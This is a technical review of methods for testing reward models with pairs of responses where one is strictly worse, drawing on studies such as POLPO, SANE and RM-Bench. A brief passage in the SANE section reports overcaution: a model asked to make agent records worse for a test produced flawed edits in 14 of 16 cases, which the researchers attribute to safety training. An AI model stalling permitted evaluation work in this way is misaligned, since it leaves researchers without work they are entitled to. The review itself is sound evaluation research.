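Comparing these results with those from 2024 is a poor way to measure progress, because one false step in a long research record is harder to find than an error in a single answer. Length clearly matters. When the models judged individual steps instead of the whole record, accuracy on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a few flaws, such as an answer that drifts off topic, were easier to see in the whole record.

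*Time to REFLECT* counts a tie as a failure, and evaluators that give whole-number scores often tie, so a result of 47.5% is not worse than chance. A reward model whose scores have many decimal places almost never ties, so it would get about half the pairs right by guessing. Testers who compare the two kinds of evaluator should report ties separately from reversals, where the degraded response scores higher.

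### Errors in formal proofs

Formal mathematics removes most doubt about which response is worse, because a program called Lean can check whether a proof is valid. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) took correct proofs of competition problems and used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate incorrect versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. The models being tested got credit for a pair only if they picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

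| How the incorrect version was made | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | Gödel-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% | 8% |
| Comments defending a failed proof | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% | 28% |
| Python code in place of a proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% | 46% |
| A typical mistake by proof-writing models | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
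| A long, elaborate but wrong proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% | 22% |

Selene and CompassJudger are models for comparing answers, while Gödel writes proofs. CompassJudger rejected the Python code every time but almost never rejected the long wrong proofs, so an average over the five rows would hide most of the findings. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average of the five models and did worst on the small single changes. Since it also generated the errors, some of its lead may come from being better at detecting its own mistakes.

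Strictly speaking, only the first row uses degraded responses. For the second row, the researchers added misleading comments to proofs that had already failed, and for the other three, the model worked from the problem instead of editing a proof. The pairs in these four rows still count as dominance pairs if the only flaw on the list is "is not a valid Lean proof". If the list also included "gives no explanation", a failed proof with comments and a valid proof without them would be incomparable. Single changes avoid this problem because they leave the rest of the proof alone, and Lean confirms that the original passes and the copy fails.

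The same table gives some reason to build a separate set of pairs for each flaw. A reward model can be very good at detecting that an answer is in the wrong language but very bad at detecting that an argument breaks down halfway, and a tester needs to know which flaw the model misses.

### Ladders of accumulating flaws

A tester can add a second flaw to the degraded response and then a third. The three edits turn A into B, then C, then a new response, H, which has all three flaws on the original list.

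| Response | Edit to the response above it | Flaws | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 42 |
| B | "tiny bits of gas bounce the blue light around" becomes "Rayleigh scattering redirects the blue light" | J | 39 |
| C | "some blue light is bouncing towards your eyes" becomes "blue light from the sea is bouncing towards your eyes" | J, F | 41 |
| H | a new opening: "You asked why the sky is blue and not some other colour, and that was a question about the colour of the sky." | J, F, L | 64 |

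The padding in H adds no explanation, so no reader has a reason to want it. Swapping "blue" and "red" in the second sentence would have been a more obvious way to create C, but it would have added two flaws, because the answer would also have contradicted its own conclusion.

Four responses give six ranked pairs: A with B, C and H, B with C and H, and C with H. Only three of the steps are independent. If the score falls from A to B, from B to C and from C to H, the other three pairs must also be ranked correctly. Counting all six pairs also makes mistakes look smaller. Suppose a reward model scores the four responses 5, 3, 4 and 1. It has rewarded the factual error by scoring C above B, so its accuracy is 67% over the three steps but 83% over the six pairs. A ladder of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 steps, so longer ladders exaggerate the amount of evidence more.

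The order of the edits matters too. This ladder tests the factual error only in an answer that already contains jargon. A reward model might penalise the same error in plain language but not among technical terms, or the reverse. With three flaws, there are 12 ways to add one flaw to an answer that has none, one or both of the others. One ladder covers three of these, and the six possible orders cover all 12.

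Gharsallah and colleagues built a series of five answers to each of 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with errors added at each step. In their example, the question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first edit changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. Later edits change the year to 1781, make the holiday unofficial, and finally replace British rule with Spanish rule. But these edits don't make the answer worse in every respect. After the first edit, the answer still says that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2", which doesn't fit the new date of August 5. Two steps later, this becomes "several days earlier, on August 2", which does fit. The later answer has more errors but fewer contradictions, so if the list of flaws included self-contradiction, neither answer would be strictly worse than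 the other.

Each evaluator's score is its Kendall's tau, the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.86 out of a possible 1, the highest among the models that graded answers directly. Programs that split an answer into separate claims and checked each against the correct answer scored 0.94 to 0.96. The experiments date from 2025 and used fairly small models, so the gap between the methods may have changed.

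A tau of 0.86 may mean that the evaluator misorders about one in six pairs of neighbouring answers. If the figure is an average over ladders and no scores tie, 93% of pairs are in the right order, so 0.7 of the ten pairs in a typical ladder are wrong. Mistakes are most likely between neighbouring answers, which differ least. If all of them occur there, the evaluator gets 0.7 of every four steps wrong. Reporting accuracy for each step removes the need for these assumptions and shows which flaw caused the errors.

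A good result on a ladder doesn't show that a reward model can tell a sound answer from a flawed one elsewhere. In the image study, the program that best separated clean photographs from damaged ones without seeing the originals was unremarkable at ordering levels of damage.

### Inserted flaws and natural ones

Inserted flaws may be easier to spot than the flaws in ordinary responses. An edit can clash with the sentences around it, as the August date did, and a reward model might penalise the clash without detecting the factual error. If one language model writes every degraded response, its habits of phrasing may also appear in all of them, and a reward model could score well by penalising those habits. Having the same language model paraphrase the good response, as Gharsallah and colleagues did before they added any errors, helps guard against this by giving both versions its style.

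Inserted flaws may also be harder to notice than natural ones. The editors in *Time to REFLECT* had to keep each flaw plausible and confined to one place in an otherwise competent report, whereas a naturally weak report has several faults. Accuracy on inserted flaws, whether high or low, is therefore uncertain evidence of accuracy on natural text.

Testers can narrow the gap by copying real model failures. Ulusan and colleagues had Claude sort the mistakes in failed proofs by two families of proof-writing models, then used the common types, such as applying the wrong assumption, for one of their five sets. *Time to REFLECT* checked its list of flaws against unedited runs by research agents and kept a separate category for failures the list didn't cover. A flaw that turns up often in that category belongs in the next version of the test.

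## Finding strictly worse responses among ordinary samples

To avoid the doubts about inserted flaws, testers can instead sample several responses to a prompt, run the same pass-or-fail checks on each, count every failed check as a flaw, and keep the dominance pairs. For the sky prompt, a program can count the words, while a person or a language model checks for jargon and factual errors.

The comparison needs no judgment, so a short program should do it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave this step to language models. They told the models which response had won on each of five criteria and instructed them to name no winner if each response was better on something. Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off got every dominance pair and every identical pair right, but they still named a winner on 9% to 81% of the 1,345 incomparable pairs. In all 577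 cases where a model chose the same response after the two swapped places, it had picked the one that won on more criteria, although it had been told not to count. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but a program that compares the two lists of results would never break it.

### How many pairs survive

Suppose each of K possible flaws occurs in a response with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. In a pair of responses, the chance that only the first has a given flaw is pq, and the chance is the same for only the second. The two responses match on that flaw with probability 1 − 2pq.

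The first response is at least as good on every flaw if it never has one that the second lacks. This has probability (1 − pq)^K. It includes the cases where the two responses have identical flaws, which have probability (1 − 2pq)^K, so those have to come off. Either response could be the better one, so the result doubles:

share of dominance pairs = 2[(1 − pq)^K − (1 − 2pq)^K]

With three flaws that each occur half the time, this is 2(0.422 − 0.125), or 59%. The table gives other cases, rounded to whole percentages.

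| Chance of each flaw | Number of flaws | Dominance pairs | Identical flaws | Incomparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| 50% | 5 | 41% | 3% | 56% |
| 50% | 10 | 11% | under 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 3 | 40% | 55% | 4% |
| 10% | 5 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| 10% | 20 | 27% | 2% | 72% |

Two responses that differ on d flaws form a dominance pair only when every difference favours the same response, which has probability 2^(1−d). A pair with one difference always qualifies, a pair with two qualifies half the time, and a pair with ten qualifies about once in 500. Most pairs are therefore incomparable when the list of flaws is long and the flaws are common, and most have no differences when the list is short and the flaws are rare. For long lists, the share of dominance pairs peaks slightly above 50%, when two responses differ on about 1.4 flaws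 on average.

The same problem occurs in engineering design. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) notes that dominance quickly becomes less able to separate options as the number of objectives grows. In a reward model test, a long flaw list protects against wrong labels but leaves fewer dominance pairs. Eight samples make 28 pairs. With ten flaws, a tester can expect about 14 of those to be dominance pairs if each flaw occurs in 10% of samples, but only about three if each occurs in half.

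Dominance pairs are more useful when the worse response has only one extra flaw, because a mistake by the reward model can then be traced to that flaw, as with an edited pair. If there are ten possible flaws and each appears in 10% of responses, about 60% of dominance pairs are like this. In the rest, the worse response has two or more extra flaws, so a correct score doesn't show which of them the reward model detected.

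### When flaws come together

Real flaws are seldom independent. A weak language model tends to make several mistakes in one answer, while a strong one makes few, so there are more dominance pairs than the formula predicts. Suppose half the samples come from a strong model with a 10% chance of each of ten flaws, and half from a weak model with a 50% chance of each. Among pairs with one response from each model, about 60% are dominance pairs, and the strong model's response is nearly always the better one. Among all pairs, including those from the same model, the figure is 45%. If every response instead had the average 30% chance of each flaw, with the flaws independent, it would be 18%.

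Pan and colleagues' pairs show the same pattern. Four randomised response generators answered 700 simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, and each answer passed or failed on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 (61%) were dominance pairs, 289 (7%) had identical results and 1,345 (32%) were incomparable. If all the answers had come from one source with independent flaws, and 7% of pairs had identical results, at most 52% could have been dominance pairs, whatever the rate of each flaw. The actual share was higher, so the generators probably differed in quality.

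Mixing strong and weak models is an easy way to get more pairs where one response is strictly worse. But the better response will usually come from the strong model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style.

Flaws that trade off against each other make dominance pairs rarer. If every answer about the sky either ran over the word limit or left out the explanation, but never both, there would be no dominance pairs. Flaws that always occur together don't give the most pairs either. Ten such flaws behave like one, so the two responses differ in at most half of all pairs.

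### Mistakes in the checks

The label on a sampled pair is only as reliable as the checks, and small error rates add up across them. Suppose two responses are both flawless, and each of ten checks wrongly fails a good response 2% of the time. The formula, with p = 0.02, gives a 30% chance that the pair looks like a dominance pair. The label on such a pair is meaningless, and a perfect reward model's ranking would contradict it half the time.

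Repeating the checks on which the two responses differ, preferably by another method, would remove many of these false pairs, but not those caused by a check that tests for the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verification, separates the verifier's mistakes from mistakes in the specification, because a better judge fixes only the verifier's. For example, a better judge could fix a jargon check that misses "Rayleigh scattering", but if the list treats every scientific term as jargon, including "gas", the tester needs to correct the list.

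People also disagree about whether a flaw is present. Pan and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same responses on separate criteria and overall. In 2,707 comparisons, a person's overall choice went against the response that dominated on their own criterion scores only 0.6% of the time. In the same comparisons, it went against the response that dominated on the other raters' average scores 28.8% of the time. People almost always choose the response that dominates on their own scores, so most of the disagreement comes from how they score the criteria, and an automatic check may score them differently too.

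A tester might try to avoid borderline cases by choosing pairs with a large gap in overall score. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such a rule for choosing training pairs. The chosen response must get full credit on every essential criterion, except that it may get partial credit on one. The rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. For each prompt, the method takes the four qualifying pairs with the largest gap. These thresholds favour clear differences but don't guarantee dominance, since the chosen response may get partial credit on a criterion where the rejected one gets full credit. The method also uses each response at most twice. Dominance tests could adopt this limit to keep one flawless response from appearing in most of a prompt's pairs.

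### Training a language model on dominance pairs

The most detailed evidence on sampled dominance pairs comes from training. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called POLPO, which samples eight or 16 responses to each prompt, runs every check on each response, and ranks one response above another only if it dominates the other. Pairs with identical or incomparable results stay unranked.

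In one example, the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. POLPO ranks the first program above the third and ranks no other pair. Ranking by pass rate would also put the first above the second. A reward given only for passing every test would treat all three as equal. POLPO then adjusts the policy to make its ranked pairs jointly more probable, calculating over all the rankings compatible with those pairs.

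Incomparable responses were uncommon. On APPS and AceCode, two collections of programming problems, 14–23% of groups contained both dominance pairs and incomparable pairs. On MBPP, where each problem has three tests, the share was at most about 7% with the smaller of two language models and 2% with the larger. If the three tests were independent and programs passed each half the time, at least 97% of groups of eight would contain an incomparable pair.

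A program usually passes all of its tests or none of them. Before training, the smaller model's programs passed all three MBPP tests on 30.0% of problems and passed 34.4% of tests on average, so few programs were partly right. Many dominance pairs on these problems just compare a working program with a broken one.

Checks on separate instructions, such as a word limit and a ban on commas, conflict more often. Before training, 9% of groups on one instruction dataset (IFM5), 31% on another (MulDimIF) and 29% on a set of mathematics problems with added instructions (MathIF) contained both kinds of pair. Training reduced these shares to 1%, under 1% and 12%, mainly because in more groups, every response had the same results. On MulDimIF, the share of such groups rose from 25% to 89%. A tester who samples from a good policy may therefore find few useful pairs and need harder prompts, weaker models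 or edited responses. When results do differ, the group nearly always contains a dominance pair; at most about 1% of groups had differing results without one.

To test the dominance rule, Yamashita and colleagues ran POLPO again with programs ranked by pass rate. On MBPP, the smaller model (Qwen3-0.6B) completely solved 44.7% of problems after training on dominance rankings and 42.0% after training on pass-rate rankings. For the larger model (Qwen3-4B), the figures were 67.9% and 67.4%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. The gain in the average share of tests passed was clearer, at 3.9 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger.

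Gains of that size are surprising because more than nine in ten MBPP groups had no incomparable responses, and in such groups ranking by dominance and ranking by pass rate give the same order. The effect may have built up over training, but each result averages only three runs, and the pass-rate version used the learning rate that the researchers had chosen for the dominance version.

The next table compares POLPO with two other ways of training on the same checks. One uses GRPO, a standard method, to reward the model for the share of checks it passes. The other uses POLPO's dominance pairs but trains on each pair separately. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which each trained model met every requirement.

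| Task | Reward for pass rate | Dominance pairs, one at a time | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, smaller model | 42.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, larger model | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, with reasoning on | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

POLPO came first on all six tests, though the APPS and MathIF results come from one training run each. Learning from the pairs one at a time did worse than the pass-rate reward on all three programming tests, so the dominance labels alone don't explain POLPO's lead there. But on IFM5, learning from the pairs one at a time gave almost the whole gain without POLPO's joint calculation.

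### A requirement that almost every sample failed

Yamashita and colleagues also ran a small experiment showing that a program can miss a requirement and still get a high average score. The task was a version of the programming exercise FizzBuzz. Given a number, the program should return "Fizz" for a multiple of 3, "Buzz" for a multiple of 11, "FizzBuzz" for a multiple of both, and the number itself otherwise. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check. Only 33 is a multiple of both 3 and 11, so a program that fails to return "FizzBuzz" but is otherwise correct passes 59 of the 60 checks.

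After 153,600 sampled programs, training on the pass rate had reached an average of 98.07%, but the chance of a correct result for 33 was only 0.03%, compared with 99.28% with POLPO. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a completely correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 samples on average. The pass-rate method did so in only one of five runs, even with 512,000 samples.

A reward model test can have the same gap. If nearly every sampled program fails on 33, few pairs will contain one program that passes and one that fails, so few will test whether the reward model scores the failing program lower. A thousand dominance pairs could include none that test for a serious flaw. Testers should count the pairs for each flaw and use edited responses where sampling produces too few.

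POLPO trains a policy and computes scores from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. Its results suggest that dominance pairs are useful for training, but they don't show that a reward model with high dominance accuracy is a good one.

### Pairs that tie on the only check

With a single check, the formula reduces to 2pq, so at most half the pairs are usable and the rest are ties. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) collected answers from 10 to 27 language models on each of five benchmarks and asked a judge model which of two answers was more likely to be correct. Almost 60% of the pairs were ties, with both answers right or both wrong.

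The judge had to choose anyway, and repetition was one of the things that influenced its choice. Some models don't stop after the final answer, but repeat it or invent new questions. The researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer did this and added three repeats of the question and answer to one of the two. Without the repeats, OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, had chosen the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the first answer contained the repeats and rose to 81% when the second did. On 108 pairs with exactly one right answer, the repeats made no clear difference.

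Repetition is reasonable to penalise, so testers could add "repeats itself after answering" to the flaw list. On the benchmark used for this experiment, exactly one answer had this flaw in 46.7% of the pairs that tied on correctness, and all of those would become dominance pairs. However, a right answer that repeats itself and a wrong answer that doesn't would become incomparable.

Tied pairs can still help rank language models. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only tied pairs, the result resembled the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. More accurate models also tend to write tidier answers, which helps when ranking models but isn't grounds for calling one correct answer better than another.

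### Rankings from conflicting human judgments

People can also do the checking by comparing sampled responses directly, as Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did in *CHEEMS* for CheemsBench, a test of reward models in Chinese. They sampled five responses to each prompt and gave annotators five tasks, each a comparison of three responses. The annotators' preferences sometimes formed a cycle, with one response above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A program merged the responses in each cycle into a single rank, treating them as comparable in quality, and repeated this until no cycles remained.

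The result is a full ranking with ties, such as one response first, two tied for second and two tied for third, though the paper calls it a partial ranking. Each prompt has ten possible pairs. One response ranked above the other in about 68% of pairs for prompts from public datasets (7,838 pairs from 1,146 prompts) and 73% for prompts from real users (9,762 pairs from 1,346 prompts). The original judgments conflicted with the final ranking 20% of the time for the public prompts and 22% for the users' prompts. When GPT-4o did the annotation instead, the rates were 26% and 32%.

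CheemsBench was harder for the reward models of the time than the original RewardBench, an older English test. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ranked about 75% of the pairs correctly on CheemsBench, compared with 94% on RewardBench. It got every pair right for only about a third of the CheemsBench prompts.

Merging circles removes contradictions, but it can delete a comparison that nobody disputes. On the sky prompt, an annotator who cares most about length prefers C, which has jargon and an error, to the over-long D. Another, who cares most about jargon, prefers D to B. Everyone prefers B to C, because C is B with an error added. These judgments form a circle, so the program would give B, C and D the same rank, and the only dominance pair would disappear from the test. Checking each response for flaws before merging would have kept that pair, because the tester could rank B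 above C and leave D unranked against both.

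## Checking that nothing else changed between the two responses

A response with an added flaw is strictly worse than the original only if the edit improved nothing. Edits often improve something, especially when a language model makes them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one feature of each film review and leave everything else alone, but it nearly always also corrected the spelling mistakes.

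The table shows some ways this could happen on the sky prompt. J stands for jargon, L for running over the word limit, and F for a factual error.

| Response and intended flaw | What else the edit changed | Flaws before | Flaws after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, factual error | plain words replaced "Rayleigh scattering" | J | F | incomparable |
| D, factual error | a sentence disappeared, so the answer now fits the limit | L | F | incomparable |
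| A, jargon | the opening became friendlier | none | J | worse by the list, but some readers may prefer it |
| A, factual error | the answer now contradicts itself | none | F and a contradiction | strictly worse, but with two new flaws |

If an edit meant to make a response worse also removes a flaw or improves the tone, a reward model may have good reason to prefer the edited response, and the test would wrongly count that as a mistake. If the edit introduces a contradiction, the label is still correct, but the reward model may score the response lower because of the contradiction even if it fails to detect the intended error. Pairs found among ordinary samples can have the same problems if the responses differ in a quality that the checks leave out.

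### Three checks on a generated test

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, offer a way to find out where generated tests go wrong. SANE is a system in which a language model writes tests for AI judges that score text on one quality, such as toxicity. Each test specifies a change to the text and the effect that this should have on the score, and the system then produces examples. Three questions decide whether an example is valid:

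- Does the test suit the criterion? Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage, so no single expected effect fits both.
- Did the edit happen? The editing model may have made a different change or none.
- Does the expected effect apply to this example? Suppose the instruction is to make response A false by changing a colour, and the editor writes that gas bounces "violet" light around much more than red. The edit happened, but the sentence is still true, because air scatters violet light even more than blue.

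Ludwick and Hsiao tried SANE on judges of faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They compared it with the *Judge Reliability Harness*, which applies a fixed set of tests written by people. Claude Opus 5 generated the examples for both systems, ten for each test that suited the criterion being judged.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate tests | 133 | 35 |
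| Test suits the criterion | 81% | 71% |
| Edit happened, if the test was suitable | 71% | 86% |
| Expected effect applies, if the edit happened | 99% | 99% |
| Candidates that pass all three checks | 57% | 61% |
| Tests with at least six valid examples out of ten | 77 | 21 |
| Of these, tests that exposed a fault in a judge | 31 | 10 |
| Rank agreement with human-labelled data | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Without the checks, 43% of SANE's candidates would have gone into the test with something wrong. The most common problem was that the edit hadn't happened.

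SANE found more faults because it produced more tests, not because its tests were more often valid. When Ludwick and Hsiao kept only tests with ten valid examples out of ten, 8 of SANE's 22 remaining tests exposed a fault, compared with 7 of the older harness's 14. But SANE found faults in the judges of all five qualities, while the older harness found none in the judges of professionalism or toxicity.

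The rank agreement compares how 11 judge models rank by pass rate on the faithfulness tests with how they rank at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones in FaithBench, a human-labelled dataset. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. SANE's 0.85 is strong evidence that its faithfulness tests measure something people also care about, but it covers only one of the five qualities, and the harness had just 55 valid examples to SANE's 165.

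GPT-5.2, rather than a person, decided which examples were valid. It answered each of the three questions three times, and the majority answer counted. Repeating the questions reduces random errors but not systematic ones, since the same model will tend to miss the same thing each time. Different models can disagree a lot on this kind of task. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), language models from three providers looked for wrong labels in a public set of human preferences, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38. The 57% is therefore GPT-5.2's estimate, and a panel of people might give a different one.

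The third check has to be stricter for reward models. A toxicity judge's score shouldn't depend on whether an edit also made the prose smoother, so SANE's check doesn't need to cover this. A reward model's score covers every aspect of a response, so the tester has to check whether the degraded response is better in any respect. Far more than 1% of examples could fail this check.

Human review is most useful where the text is long. In the Judge Reliability Harness's trials, the reviewer accepted the edits to short answers unchanged. A model also edited records of AI agents at work, and the reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 that the model had tried to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 that it had tried to improve. The researchers attribute this to the model's safety training, which made it reluctant to write bad behaviour.

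### How RM-Bench separates errors from style

A widely used test of reward models, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tackles the problem of unwanted changes by controlling style. Earlier tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, whereas Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers wherever they could. There are 1,327 prompts in four areas:

- Chat (129 prompts): GPT-4o answered a question about the world and then inserted a factual error, following 23 worked examples of corrupted sentences. People checked that the original was correct and that the error was really there.
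- Mathematics (529) and code (228): the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, using known solutions and program tests to tell them apart.
- Safety (441): one response answers the request and the other refuses it.

Each response then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's first version was usually detailed and used Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a short one. A summary can leave out an error in a minor detail, so anyone who uses this method should check the short versions again.

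Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one make nine comparisons for each prompt.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the Easy ones, the right answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted, while in the Hard ones, the wrong answer has the extra detail or formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would get nearly all the Easy comparisons right and nearly all the Hard ones wrong, so its average would be close to the 50% expected from guessing. A rule based only on length scored 46.8% in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

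The next table gives percentage accuracy on RM-Bench. The 2024 results come from Liu and colleagues. The 2025 results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a series of reward models, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints them.

| Reward model | Results from | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
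| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the richer style. In 2025, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters had a higher average than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Scores have stayed high in 2026. *CLM-as-a-Judge* measured 92.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model in October, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 91.5% for a general language model with a structured judging procedure. Not all general models do this well, and Qwen3-32B scored 72.6% as an ordinary judge in the October comparison.

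Some of the improvement may come from learning this particular test. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels by finding items where stronger models agreed with the label less often than weaker ones. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar reward models. It may have seen the test items in training, or its training labels may follow the same patterns. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because Skywork hasn't released the data.

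Liu and colleagues also checked whether higher RM-Bench scores correlate with better policies after training. They took four reward models trained on different preference datasets and measured how well the policies trained on their scores did at mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points (four reward models in three areas), so the evidence is weak. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, and a different choice could have changed the result.

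### Which RM-Bench pairs come close to dominance

The short chat pairs come closest to changing nothing but the error. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is the same except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition", which makes it strictly worse. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer in such a pair 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so it ranked them correctly, but by only 0.01.

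The longer chat pairs differ in other ways too. The detailed wrong answer about the cat leaves out that Schrödinger was Austrian and proposed the experiment in 1935, and its Markdown version also leaves out the Geiger counter and the hammer. Those omissions only make the wrong answer worse. But the detailed wrong answers are longer on average than the right ones (406 tokens, or pieces of words, against 351), and some of the extra text could be useful to a reader. Testers should therefore check even same-style pairs one by one.

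In same-style mathematics and code pairs, the right and wrong answers have almost the same average length, but they are separate attempts at the problem, so the wrong one may have the clearer explanation. These are dominance pairs if the flaw list contains only correctness, but they need checking if it also includes clarity.

In the Hard comparisons, the right answer is worse on style. The short correct answer about the cat leaves out detail that the long wrong answer includes. If missing detail counts as a flaw, neither answer is strictly worse than the other, and Liu and colleagues resolved the tradeoff by always ranking the correct answer higher. *BiasReducer* (2026) also describes these comparisons as a conflict between style and quality.

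Someone who thinks style has no value can still treat the Hard comparisons as dominance pairs. A word limit can swap the roles of Easy and Hard. If the reader asked for under 60 words, as in the sky prompt, a 400-token answer has an extra flaw. A short right answer then dominates a long wrong one, while a long right answer and a short wrong one are incomparable. Only the Normal comparisons avoid the question of which style is better.

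Land and Bikel's audit gives some evidence that the Hard labels are less reliable. After excluding pairs on which every general language model agreed, they flagged 13% of the Normal chat comparisons and 32% of the Hard ones as probably mislabelled, although both sets use the same facts and the same inserted errors. They suggest that forcing the correct answer to be brief can lower its quality more than the error would. Another possibility is that the labels are correct and strong language models share a bias toward detailed answers. A second language model reviewed the flagged items from all seven benchmarks and judged 81% wrong or debatable, but it may share that bias.

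*Patterning in Practice* separates the two abilities more clearly with an experiment that changed a reward model's training to make it rely less on style. Its Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% and its Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, but its Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The model relied less on style but had not become much better at detecting errors. In the table above, SOLAR shows the opposite leaning, scoring higher on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. A dominance test of error detection should therefore use the Normal comparisons and report the others separately.

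### Refusals

RM-Bench's safety pairs also need checking. They use 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer to each prompt, and a refusal when instructed to be over-cautious. The refusal is strictly worse if the answer is accurate and the request really is harmless.

For 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the harmful answer. A reward model could get these pairs right by preferring GPT-4o's style. Whether one response is strictly worse also depends on how the tester words the flaws. If the list includes both "gives dangerous help" and "leaves the question unanswered", each response has a flaw the other lacks, so neither is strictly worse. Replacing the second item with "refuses a harmless request" makes the refusal strictly better, but only for reviewers who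 agree that the request is harmful.

Reward models already scored well on the safety pairs in 2024. The Skywork model with the highest overall average got 95.7% of them right, compared with 54.5% of the code pairs. Land and Bikel flagged only 5–6% of the safety labels, so most models' choices seem to match those labels. To rule out the possibility that reward models are recognizing style, a tester could have one model rewrite both responses, then check that the refusals are still refusals and the harmful answers are still harmful.

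### Rewrites that should make no difference

Harmless edits show how much the score moves when quality stays the same. Suppose rewording response A usually moves its score by about 0.5 in either direction, and adding a factual error lowers it by 0.2. The reward model ranks that pair correctly, but a different wording of A could easily have reversed the ranking.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench, usually to both responses at once. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, and spaces around punctuation marks. Changing both responses is a useful precaution because few edits are perfectly neutral. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer makes it uglier, for example, but if both answers get them, the better one should still rank higher. For one reward model trained in the standard way, the changes lowered accuracy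 from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points in each area.

One of the changes exposed a fault in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the right answer had its result in a box and the wrong answer had its result under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore identify the right answer from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%.

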